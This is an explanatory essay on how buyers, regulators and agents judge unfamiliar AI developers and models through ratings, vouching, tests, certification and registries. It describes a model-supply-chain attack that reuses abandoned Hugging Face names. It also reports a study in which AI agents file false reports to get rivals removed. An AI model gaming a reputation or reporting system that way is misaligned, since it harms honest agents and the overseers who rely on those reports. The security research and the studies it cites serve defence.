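# How reputation and vouching are used to judge unfamiliar AI developers and models

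## What there is to go on when a developer or model has no record

Reputation and vouching are two ways to decide whether to rely on an unfamiliar AI developer or model. Buyers face this decision when a new product appears, regulators when an unfamiliar company comes before them, and AI agents (language models connected to tools and memory so they can carry out tasks on their own) when they hand part of a job to another agent. Without direct experience, they fall back on the stranger's recorded conduct, the record of a group it belongs to, the word of someone they already trust, an independent test, or a certificate. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists studied most of these long before AI developers existed.

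A November 2026 listing on OpenRouter's *Stealth* page offers a free model called Crouton Alpha for coding, tool use and document analysis. It accepts about a million tokens (fragments of words) at a time, and its provider, like Hunter Alpha's, has chosen to stay anonymous. Suppose a firm wants it to read several thousand supplier contracts. The listing's only assurance about data is that the provider may keep prompts and answers but does not train on them. OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) explains that users get free access in return for their data, and that the model can disappear without notice. It also bars users from sending health or financial information, which may rule out some of the contracts. OpenRouter promises to replace each user's identity with a scrambled code and to forbid the provider, by contract, from working out who the user is. But supplier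 contracts name the parties, so the firm would have to rely on the provider to keep its word.

The firm can find out in an afternoon of testing whether the model reads contracts well, but more testing won't reveal what an unnamed company does with the copies.

### Competence and conduct

Trust is the decision to rely on a developer or system, and trustworthiness is how well it will in fact behave when someone does. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, make nearly the same distinction, treating trust as an attitude of one party and trustworthiness as a property of the other. They also distinguish trust that is justified because the other party is trustworthy from trust that is justified because the available evidence makes it reasonable to think so. A buyer can only work with the evidence, so a firm that checks everything it can may make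 a reasonable decision and still get cheated.

How much evidence is enough depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how AI agents assign tasks to one another, treats reputation as an agent's public history and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets for each task. An agent's history might be enough for a firm to let it translate a press release, but not nearly enough to let it run payroll.

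The evidence also has to show both competence and good conduct. Competence is the ability to do the task. Good conduct, which Manzini and colleagues call alignment, means acting in the user's interest while doing it. Their example is an assistant that books holidays. The user thinks of it as a friend with good taste, but its developer built it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for preferential treatment. It may be excellent at booking and still fail to act in the user's interest. An assistant can also lack competence without anybody having meant harm. For example, a medical assistant trained on forum posts by laypeople could give persuasive but unsafe advice.

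Evidence of competence is far easier to get than evidence of good conduct. A trial or a benchmark score shows competence at once, whereas bad conduct may show only when the provider has something to gain and nobody is looking. People then tend to infer good conduct from competence. Manzini and colleagues suggest that users of a medical assistant may come to expect a doctor's commitment to the patient from it, though they have seen only that it talks like a doctor. Companies have little reason to correct this impression. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) observe in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* that AI firms market their products as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for failures.

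Some philosophers would not speak of trust in a case like Crouton Alpha. On one view that Manzini and colleagues discuss, trust requires beliefs about the other party's motives and commitments. Where nobody can form such beliefs, only confidence is possible, and it comes from the laws, professional norms and certificates around the other party. A buyer cannot assess the motives of a company without a name, so the firm with the contracts has to look at the arrangements around the model, starting with the service where it found the model.

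### Model-sharing sites, gateways and registries

Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. People get them mainly from public model-sharing sites, where users upload them. Hugging Face, one such site, hosts more than two million models. Each is stored in a repository, a folder that keeps earlier versions of its files, with a model card describing its uses and limitations. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can keep its contracts to itself, but it has to open a stranger's files. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warns in its *Hugging Face* guide that models sometimes contain viruses or other harmful code, and adds that users can see the results of a security scan before they download. The scan looks for malicious code and doesn't test whether the model gives honest answers.

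A model gateway forwards requests to models that run on their providers' computers, so the customer's data leaves the firm. OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes one interface and one bill for many providers' models, with an automatic switch to the next provider when one returns an error. OpenRouter sorts providers by what they do with prompts and answers: some don't routinely store them, some store them only to prevent abuse, and some store them and may train on them. When it cannot confirm a provider's policy, it sends that provider nothing unless the customer has turned on a setting that permits training. The gateway thus does some of the vetting that the customer would otherwise have to do.

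Agent registries are directories where agents and the people who run them look up other agents. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, compared five designs that differ widely in how they check publishers. The MCP Registry, a central list of tool servers that agents can connect to, makes publishers sign in through the code-hosting site GitHub and prove control of a company's web domain before publishing under it. The AGNTCY directory attaches signatures to its entries, NANDA's design uses credentials that software can verify, and Microsoft's directory lets a business manage agents under its own access rules. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an agent publishes a "card" that lists its own skills. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) points out that a malicious agent can therefore claim skills it lacks or copy the identity of a reputable service.

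Even the stricter designs mostly establish who published an entry and whether anyone has altered it since. ERC-8004, a protocol that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, was meant to go further, with separate registries for identities, feedback from clients and independent checks of an agent's work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found more than 170,000 agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file with at least one live service behind it. The registry for independent checks had not come into use on any of the three chains. Being listed is therefore very weak evidence that an agent works, let alone that it behaves well.

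### What the buyer is judging

A listing can involve up to four things that a buyer might judge: a developer, an account name, a model version and a running agent. Evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The developer is the person or organisation that made the model. It can build a record over many products, and a customer or regulator can hold it to account if they know who it is. There is often more than one developer, since one company may train a model that another turns into a product. Manzini and colleagues concede that their division into "assistant" and "developer" is too simple for this reason.

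An account name does not establish who runs the account. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* define an organisation as a workspace that represents a legal entity, a number of users, or both, so an account with a company-like name may not belong to a company. Someone has already used OpenAI's name for a fake repository. On OpenRouter, successive anonymous providers can share the label "stealth", so a buyer can't use a good experience with one stealth model to judge the maker of the next.

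A model version is one particular set of trained parameters. A buyer who has the files can use software to check whether they are the same ones someone else examined. *AgentHub* (2025) proposes a registry that applies this idea to agents. It stores the description of each agent version under a hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes whenever they do. The rest of the listing can change, but a client can recalculate the hash to check that the version's description has not. Someone who uses Crouton Alpha through a gateway can't run this kind of check because they don't have the files.

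A running agent consists of a model version and its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Two agents built on the same model can behave quite differently if, for example, one can only read documents and the other can make payments. An agent should also have a principal, the legally identifiable person or organisation responsible for it, but many registry entries do not lead to one. Agents can also be hard to tell apart. *Anduin* (2026) is a design that derives ratings from payments between agents. When several agents share one payment address, the rating reflects their combined histories rather than any single agent's.

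### The newcomer problem

A newcomer is a developer, account, model or agent with no record that the person judging it can use. Ratings don't help it at first. In *Anduin*, a newly listed provider stays unrated until at least one buyer with overlapping dealings has tried it, and a buyer with no purchases of its own sees no ratings for anyone. Nobody has a reason to go first, and if everybody waits, good newcomers never get the chance to show that they are good. In *Wiser Together*, a philosophical defence of reputation as evidence about whom to believe, Jarczewski (2025) acknowledges that people who listen only to recognised experts will miss real ones, including newcomers and anonymous contributors.

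Accepting everyone has a drawback too, because it can reward the worst newcomers. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses the incentives of an agent that can build a valuable reputation, misbehave, and then abandon its identity. If buyers treat a new name as well as an established one, the agent loses nothing by misbehaving and starting again under a new name.

Some arithmetic makes the trade-off clearer. Let *p* be the share of newcomers who are good, *G* the gain from dealing with a good one and *L* the loss from dealing with a bad one. Accepting a newcomer at random pays on average when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as

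*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the firm with the contracts would save £10,000 if the anonymous provider is honest and lose £190,000 if the provider leaks the contracts. The firm should go ahead only if it believes that more than 95% of such providers are honest. If it sends only contracts that are already public, so that the saving falls to £5,000 and the possible loss to £10,000, the required share drops to two thirds. The share of honest providers, *p*, also varies between marketplaces. A marketplace known for accepting everyone will attract more dishonest providers, which lowers *p*.

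Sending only the public contracts is a small example of what *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls graduated authority. Agents with low trust work under spending caps and compulsory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with little intervention. This lets a newcomer earn a record without putting much at risk. But it takes time, and good behaviour on small jobs is weaker evidence about large ones because there is more to steal.

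### Five kinds of evidence

To judge a newcomer as better or worse than average, a buyer needs evidence that separates good newcomers from bad ones. Jarczewski uses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's list for laypeople choosing between rival experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, signs of interest or bias, and track records. For AI agents, *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites six categories from Hu and Rong: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. Stake (a deposit the agent can forfeit) and constraint (a limit on what it can do) mainly reduce the damage from a wrong judgement, whereas evidence informs the judgement itself. In practice, buyers and regulators of AI mostly use five kinds of evidence. With each kind, the party that relied on the newcomer usually bears most of the loss from a mistake, but the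 other people involved stand to lose very different amounts.

A platform usually collects a developer's or agent's record from those who have dealt with it before. Statistical reputation is an estimate of future conduct calculated from that record. Earlier customers seldom lose anything if their ratings mislead the next one, and a gateway or marketplace may limit its own liability by contract. OpenRouter's enterprise terms of service, for instance, disclaim liability for actions by model providers that affect a customer's access to a model.

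Judging by group affiliation requires no action by the newcomer. The judge looks at the record of a company, a country, a model family or an association and applies it to a member. A mistaken inference harms the buyer if it is too generous or, if it is too harsh, an honest newcomer that never did what its group is known for.

Vouching means that a trusted party states that a newcomer can be relied on. The voucher may put its own standing at risk, which gives it a reason to be careful that an anonymous rater lacks. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026) presents RepuLink, a system that turns endorsements into a starting score. In one experiment on data from the review site Epinions, three new members each received endorsements from 50 existing members, and those whose endorsers had higher standing started with higher scores. This confirms that the formula works as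 designed, but it doesn't show whether newcomers with well-regarded endorsers later behave better, which is what a buyer cares about.

A model can have test results on its first day, because a test does not depend on anyone's earlier dealings with the model or its developer. The buyer or an outside evaluator runs the model on chosen tasks and records what it does. The tester pays for the work and may lose credibility if the results are misleading, while the buyer bears the consequences. Tests are best at measuring competence. They can also examine conduct, but only for the version and situations tested, and testing a model cannot show what its provider does with stored data.

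In certification, a third party checks a developer or system against a published standard and states that it passed. Certification can cover things that no trial of the model would reveal, such as how a company stores its customers' prompts. The certifier risks its reputation, and possibly more if the law or a contract makes it liable. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* describes credentials in agent directories as a shift from trusting the agent to verifying the issuer. A directory would list an agent as a financial adviser only if the agent had a credential from a recognised financial authority. This helps a buyer who knows the authority and has some idea of what it checks. If the issuer also has no record, the buyer faces the same problem in judging the issuer.

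## Statistical reputation as an estimate from past conduct

People who have never dealt with a developer can learn from a record of its past conduct what happened to those who have. The record also allows customers to punish bad conduct, because a developer that cheats one of them may lose others. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) connects reputation to two problems that a client faces when hiring an AI agent. The client doesn't know how good the agent is (adverse selection) and can't see everything it does on the job (moral hazard). For example, an agent that charges by the token earns more by writing needlessly long answers, and few clients would notice.

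A record helps with adverse selection by showing how earlier jobs went. It helps with moral hazard only if the agent, or the company behind it, expects to suffer for a bad entry. A company about to close may have years of informative ratings, but the threat of a bad one may no longer deter it from cheating.

### From a record to a score

The obvious way to score a record is to take the share of dealings that went well. This works badly for short records, since one good job out of one gives a perfect score and no jobs give no score at all. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula for online marketplaces that avoids both problems:

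reputation = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The extra numbers in effect start everyone with one good and one bad dealing. They come from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each long-run success rate is. Before any dealings the curve is flat, so every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Each good dealing shifts the curve towards 1 and each bad one shifts it towards 0. The score is the mean of the distribution.

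| Good dealings | Bad dealings | Score | Chance that the true success rate is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.83 | 32% |
| 90 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.5% |

The last two agents in the table both succeeded in 90% of their dealings, and their scores are close. But if a firm needs a success rate of at least 80%, the risk that an agent's true rate is lower is about one in three for the first and about one in 200 for the second. A buyer therefore needs to see the number of dealings as well as the score.

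A newcomer scores 0.50 because nothing is known about its past conduct. A marketplace with information about newcomers as a group can start them higher or lower. An agent with two good dealings and five bad ones scores 0.33, less than the 0.50 it would get by default under a new name.

Jøsang and Ismail combine feedback from several customers by adding up the positive and the negative feedback. A marketplace can give more weight to large transactions, or to raters who themselves have a good reputation. Adding reports together treats them as independent, so if a hundred customers of a model gateway complain about the same outage, the record may count one failure a hundred times.

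Old feedback also becomes less relevant as conduct changes. Jøsang and Ismail handle this with a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Whenever new feedback arrives, the system multiplies the existing totals of good and bad feedback by λ before adding it. With λ = 1 all feedback counts equally, and with λ = 0 only the latest dealing counts. An agent that does 90 good jobs and then 10 bad ones scores 0.89 without forgetting, but 0.37 with λ = 0.9. At the same λ, an agent that does the 10 bad jobs first scores 0.92. But forgetting also discards evidence, and at λ = 0.9 a record never carries more weight than ten new dealings, however long the agent has been working.

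A score is also weak evidence about work of a different kind. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, imagine two agents competing to check a financial program for security holes. One has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, confirmed by automated tests. The other has completed only 50 debugging tasks but also 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate according to expert reviewers. A single overall score would favour the first agent, although the second has far better evidence of skill at this job. Chishti and colleagues propose a separate record for each type of task, with more weight for rigorously checked results. However, dividing a record makes each part shorter, and their proposal does not prevent an established agent from having to start again without a record when it takes up a new kind of work.

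The beta model, as ElSalamouny (2009) describes it, assumes that each party has a fixed probability of success in every dealing. The score estimates that probability from past dealings. This assumption is reasonable for a fixed version of an AI model that does similar jobs under similar conditions, but it poorly describes a company that can decide when to behave badly.

### What a clean record can rule out

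Even when the assumption holds, a good score reveals little about rare disasters. An agent with 1,000 clean sessions and no failures scores 0.999, which looks close to certainty. Suppose that it actually fails in a share *p* of sessions, and that one session has no influence on the next. The chance of *n* clean sessions in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at the usual 95% standard:

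(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or one failure in 333 sessions. An agent that fails once in 400 sessions would still have about an 8% chance of completing the first 1,000 without a failure, so the record cannot rule out such an agent. Ruling it out would take about 1,200 clean sessions. A company that ran 400 sessions a day with this agent would have about one failure a day.

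For some failures, even one in 400 is far too many. A firm that would tolerate a leak of customer files in at most one session out of 100,000 would need about 300,000 clean sessions to be confident that the rate is that low. If older sessions are discounted with λ = 0.99, the record never counts for more than 100 sessions, so the upper bound on the failure rate stays at roughly 3% even after a million clean ones.

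This arithmetic also depends on someone noticing the failures. If the anonymous provider of Crouton Alpha sold a copy of a supplier contract, the customer might never find out, and the session would go into the record as a success.

Deliberate misconduct is harder still to predict because it doesn't happen at random. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through small, honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. The men were ready to give up their reputation for one big payment. Someone in that position will stay honest only if the reputation is worth more than the fraud.

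### Reputation as punishment

A bad record is a punishment when its owner loses future business because of it. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) gives the example of Uber, which can remove drivers whose ratings fall below a threshold. The paper argues that AI agents cannot hold a reputation in this sense, partly because an agent does not suffer from losing one, but the company that runs the agent can still lose customers.

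Hu and colleagues cite a condition from Nowak and Sigmund for when reputation can sustain cooperation. It belongs to the theory of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others:

*q* > *c*/*b*

Here *q* is the probability of knowing the other party's reputation, *c* is the cost of helping and *b* is the benefit of receiving help. The same reasoning applies to a developer if *c* is what it spends per customer on making its product safe and *b* is what it earns from each customer. A careful developer makes *b* − *c* per customer. A careless one saves *c* but loses the customers who know its record, so it makes *b*(1 − *q*) on average. Being careful is more profitable when *b* − *c* is greater than *b*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*. If safety costs £20 per customer and each customer brings in £100, being careful is more profitable only when more than one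 customer in five knows the developer's record.

This version assumes that customers who know nothing will buy anyway, and that those who know something are right. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) built a model in which information costs money and can be wrong. Developers choose between a safe product and an unsafe one that costs less to make. Users lose twice as much from adopting an unsafe product as they gain from adopting a safe one. Some users adopt everything and some adopt nothing. Others pay to follow a news outlet that is usually right about which developers are safe, or follow a free one that is no more accurate than a coin toss. Developers and users who do badly tend to switch to strategies that are doing better.

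The payoffs imply a condition much like Nowak and Sigmund's. Let *s* be the share of users who follow the reliable outlet and *a* the probability that its verdict is correct. Safety pays when

*s*(2*a* − 1) > *c*/*b*

In the main runs, the reliable outlet was right 90% of the time, and safety cost a quarter of what a developer earned from a user. With those figures, just under a third of users have to follow the reliable outlet to make safety worthwhile for developers. The other users, including those who rely on coin tosses, give developers no reason to be safe.

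In this model, a high share of safe developers tends not to last. On the same figures, once about 82% of developers are safe, users do better by adopting everything than by paying for news. Unsafe developers then profit from these users until reliable news is worth paying for again. This cycle can repeat indefinitely.

Markets that rely on reputation can also get stuck with every developer unsafe and no user adopting anything. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixtures of strategies, and 38.6% ended this way. In one comparison, a market kept cycling when half its developers started out safe, but collapsed when 45% did. The 38.6% isn't a forecast for real markets, because nobody knows which mixture they start from. When the researchers simulated smaller populations whose members occasionally tried a strategy at random, they regularly escaped from the bad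 state. Cooperation also broke down when safety or reliable news became too expensive, and higher costs for either required more accurate reporting to compensate.

The model leaves out biased outlets, users who read several sources, and harm to people who never chose the product. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also cite a few real cases. Google changed an AI search feature after the press reported its advice to put glue on pizza. After Vox exposed contract clauses that barred departing OpenAI staff from criticising the company, OpenAI removed them. These cases show that bad publicity can change what a company does, but they don't show how often misconduct goes unreported, and the value of *q* depends on that.

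### Inflated ratings and dishonest reports

Reputation can't inform or punish properly if the record is wrong, and many records are too favorable. Hu and colleagues report that nearly all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars, and that much of the rise in ratings came from laxer standards, not better service. Jøsang and Ismail point to missing feedback as another cause, since many people leave none and negative feedback is especially hard to obtain. If half of the unhappy customers keep quiet, an agent with 90 good dealings and 10 bad ones appears to have only 5 bad ones, and its score rises from 0.89 to 0.94.

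A high rating is useful only if bad sellers are less likely than good ones to have it. Suppose that half of all sellers are good, and that 95% of the good ones and 85% of the bad ones have more than 4.5 stars. A buyer who sees such a rating should raise their estimate that the seller is good from 50% to only 53%. A rating of 4.5 stars or fewer would be much more informative, since three quarters of the sellers who have one are bad.

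Raters may also lie to harm a competitor. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three settings in which AI agents competed: marketing on social media, chatbots trying to win users, and fishing fleets sharing a lake. In each setting, half the agents were good and half were bad. They made some of the bad agents by training a language model on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code, and the rest by instructing a model to win at all costs, in some cases with hints or orders to misuse the reporting system.

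Every agent could report rivals for breaking the rules, and at first any report permanently removed the accused agent. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the agents trained on harmful material filed many false reports, although nobody had taught them to, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that these accurate reports were also self-interested, since a rival that overfishes harms everyone on the lake.

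They then gave each reporter a reliability score, using a version of the beta formula that starts at 2/3. When the combined scores of the accusers reached a threshold, a small language model checked the accusation, and the result raised or lowered their scores. But if a dishonest reporter makes half its reports true, its score settles at 0.50 however many false ones it makes. Ye and Steinhardt tested penalties that count a false report several times as heavily as a true one and grow with each further false report. The table applies their formulas with a false report counting three times as much as a true one.

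| Rule | 50 true, 1 false | 10 true, 10 false | 100 true, 100 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| False reports count three times | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| The same, rising with each false report | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

An honest reporter who makes one mistake is barely penalized under any of the rules. Only the rising penalty keeps lowering the habitual liar's score. With a score of 0.07, the liar would have to report a rival ten times to trigger a single check.

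Ye and Steinhardt tested how well five mechanisms removed rule-breakers without removing good agents, across twelve combinations of setting and type of bad agent. The rising penalty came first or second in eleven combinations and beat the equal-weight rule in ten. The equal-weight rule did much better in the fishing setting with agents trained on harmful material. A harsher rule, which removed any agent after one rejected report, worked best against agents explicitly ordered to abuse the system. In another combination, it did worse than removing agents at random because it also punished honest mistakes.

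The rising penalty has a weakness that simulations of only 15 rounds were probably too short to reveal. Honest reporters also make mistakes, and these add up. Under the formula in the last row, a reporter who is wrong 2% of the time would score 0.61 after 1,000 reports and 0.14 after 10,000. A marketplace that used the rule for years would have to stop counting old mistakes, or it would ignore its most experienced honest reporters.

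### Choosing which results to publish

A record whose entries are all accurate can also mislead if its owner chooses which ones to show. Zhang and colleagues observe that benchmark scores already act as a kind of reputation for language models. One of the best-known sources of such scores is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into scores by estimating each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. On the Elo scale, also used in chess, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

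Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants before its Llama 4 release. According to the paper's conference abstract, the model Meta then made public took second place.

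Testing many variants and publishing the highest score inflates the result because every score contains some luck. The highest of several uncertain scores has a greater expected value than any one of them, even when the variants are identical. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different labels. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

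The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent figures. In a summary, 10 variants add about 100 points, while in the main text, 20 variants add about 50. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, objects that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. LMArena estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It also attributes the 17-point gap between the two identical copies to ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlap.

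A provider with many attempts can exploit noise in the scores, so the overlap does not refute the argument about selection. The two copies' scores had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way. Among 27 identical variants with the same margins, the highest score would be expected to be about 20 points too high. LMArena is right that new votes would gradually remove this excess.

New votes would not remove the advantage of choosing a variant that Arena's visitors really prefer. LMArena regards this as a benefit because it helps providers find their best model. But visitors may like a friendly tone or confident manner, while a firm that uses a model to read contracts needs accuracy. Singh and colleagues found that training on data from the site raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this test has only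 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so its results are weak evidence about the leaderboard.

Another dispute is over the access different companies had. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few large providers. They estimate that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena answers that it has published its testing rules since March 2024, that any provider may submit variants as capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine models in early 2025. It says open models received 40.9% of contests, which is close to the 38.6% in Singh and colleagues' figures when fully open-source models are included.

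The ranked version of Llama 4 also differed from the one people could download. The leaderboard's operator said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the ranked version to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator, now called Arena, has a policy that requires providers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is identical to the one they will release (Arena, 2026). If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest the model.

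Providers still choose among variants. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* lets them test several before release and withdraw them, though it marks a newly released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes address the problem of lucky scores, but the failed attempts remain hidden. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the operator's first reply on the grounds that the withdrawn scores would help people judge how well companies build models. A company whose 27 variants all score well is probably more dependable than one that succeeded once in 27 attempts, but a buyer who sees only the best score cannot tell them apart.

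## The same name with a different system behind it

A track record helps a buyer only if the name still refers to the system that earned it. The ranked version of Llama 4 was different from the downloadable one from the start. The system behind a name can also change later, after people have come to depend on it.

### Abandoned names on Hugging Face

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of its author's account name and the model's name. Developers write this address into their programs, which fetch the model automatically. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, reported that when an author deleted an account, anyone could register its name and publish a different model at the old address. Saraf and Balassiano work for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

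They illustrate the effect with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that use the model stop working, which gives their owners a reason to investigate. But suppose another company buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so nobody has to change their code. If a stranger then registers the old name and publishes a model under it, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the stranger's model. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* points out that this second route may arouse less suspicion because users experience no interruption.

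Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two platforms for building and running AI systems, both offered models whose authors were no longer on Hugging Face. Google marked such models as verified, but this meant only that they could run on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano took over abandoned names that the two catalogues still used and published replacement models containing code that gave them access to the machine running the model. On Vertex AI, they reached an isolated environment with limited scope. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the service running the model, which gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment. They removed the code after each demonstration.

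They also found thousands of open-source projects, including some popular ones, that referred to models at reusable addresses. The researchers describe no attack by criminals, so these findings show how many projects were exposed but not whether anyone was harmed.

Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks customers from deploying them on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano report no similar change at Microsoft or Hugging Face, and they wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained. Google's scan doesn't protect a firm whose own programs fetch models directly from Hugging Face.

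A site can avoid much of this risk by retiring old names. According to GitHub's *Username reference*, when a user renames an account, GitHub permanently retires the old address of any public repository that people had copied more than 100 times in the previous week. It applies similar rules to other heavily used software. A repository with few users may not qualify, even if a hospital uses it.

### The argument that agents cannot hold a reputation

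The system behind an AI agent's name can change while the name keeps the same owner. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu and colleagues argue that this happens so easily, and in so many ways, that language-model agents cannot support a reputation at all. They compare a rating for an agent to a credit score for someone with dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several distinct personality states. In both cases, they argue, the score belongs to a name, but the party that acts may differ from one occasion to the next.

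They begin with eight conditions they consider necessary for reputation to work. Four are mainly about information. The rated party must keep the same identity, and its past behaviour must predict its future behaviour. Other people must be able to observe what it does or hear about it reliably. Both the community and the rated party must remember what happened.

The other four are mainly about punishment. The same parties must deal with each other repeatedly, so that each has future dealings to protect. A bad reputation must hurt its owner. A new identity must be hard to get, or cheats will return under another name. Others must see what happens to cheats and learn from it.

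People roughly meet these conditions because each has one body, which persists, suffers and cannot be copied. Agents, according to Hu and colleagues, violate them in four ways:

- An operator can replace any part of an agent, including its weights (the model's trained parameters) and its coordinating software.
- A new prompt can switch its persona, the character it presents to users.
- Its memory is detachable. The weights stay the same while it works, and an operator can erase or edit anything stored outside them.
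- Anyone who has the files can copy it at almost no cost.

An AI agent's parts can be swapped and the agent can be copied freely, which undermines an identity that is lasting and hard to replace. Because its parts and persona can change, its past behaviour is a poor guide to its future behaviour, even when others have observed it accurately, and a customer may never deal with the same party twice. Its memory can also be removed, which, together with free copying, prevents it from remembering a punishment, suffering from it or learning from what happens to other agents.

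Hu and colleagues conclude that regulators and platforms should constrain agents in advance instead of rating them afterwards. They propose tying each agent's identity to its exact configuration, monitoring its actions as it works, and automatically restricting or stopping it when it departs from its declared specification.

Prediction does not require all eight conditions, so the conclusion that reputation is useless does not follow. Airlines use failure records to decide which engine parts to replace early, even though the parts cannot change their behaviour to protect a reputation. Hu and colleagues partly allow for this. They call reputation impossible for agents when it means trust in someone's commitments, but only "degraded" when it means predicting behaviour from statistics.

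### How far the argument applies to three systems

The amount of degradation depends on what can change and on who controls it.

| Violation | Downloaded model with fixed weights | Hosted model updated without notice | Agent whose prompt and tools change daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable parts | Only the user can replace them | The provider can replace any of them unseen | The operator replaces some every day |
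| Switchable persona | A new prompt can change it | An update can also change it | It may change with each day's prompt |
| Detachable memory | The model learns nothing from use | Any lasting lesson comes from the provider | Others may erase or corrupt its notes |
| Free copying | Identical copies can share a record | Resellers can claim to offer the same model | The operator can restart it under a new name |

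The argument is weakest for a model with fixed weights that a firm runs on its own machines. Because such a model cannot learn from a bad review, punishing it is pointless, but its past performance remains a good guide. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this tension. They say that future models that learn continually might remember a punishment, but that their behaviour would also keep shifting.

Copying can improve the evidence. If 50 firms run identical files on similar jobs, and each has 1,000 clean sessions, they have 50,000 between them. By the rule of 3/*n*, pooling these sessions lowers the highest plausible failure rate from 0.3% to 0.006%.

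The prompt still matters. Hu and colleagues cite research in which assigning a model a persona made its answers up to six times as toxic. In other research, therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their usual character. A model's good record at reading contracts is therefore weak evidence of how the same weights will behave in a companion chatbot.

Customers of a hosted model may not know when it changes. Many providers offer version-pinned endpoints, which are addresses that should always lead to the same version of a model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that users have no practical way to check this, and propose a cheap test. A language model calculates a probability for each token it might produce next, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. The test sends the letter "x"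 several times, records these numbers for the first token of each answer, and repeats this later. For each token it takes the difference between the earlier and later averages, ignoring the sign, and then averages over all the tokens:

*S* = mean of |earlier average − later average|

The numbers vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, partly because servers process requests in batches. To check whether *S* is larger than this noise would produce, a computer mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random many times and recalculates *S* for each split. If very few random splits give a value as large as the original *S*, the system has probably changed.

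In trials on five open-weight models, this test could detect a single step of further training. Like two other methods, it had more difficulty detecting lighter retraining, which adjusts far fewer parameters. Running the test hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the other two.

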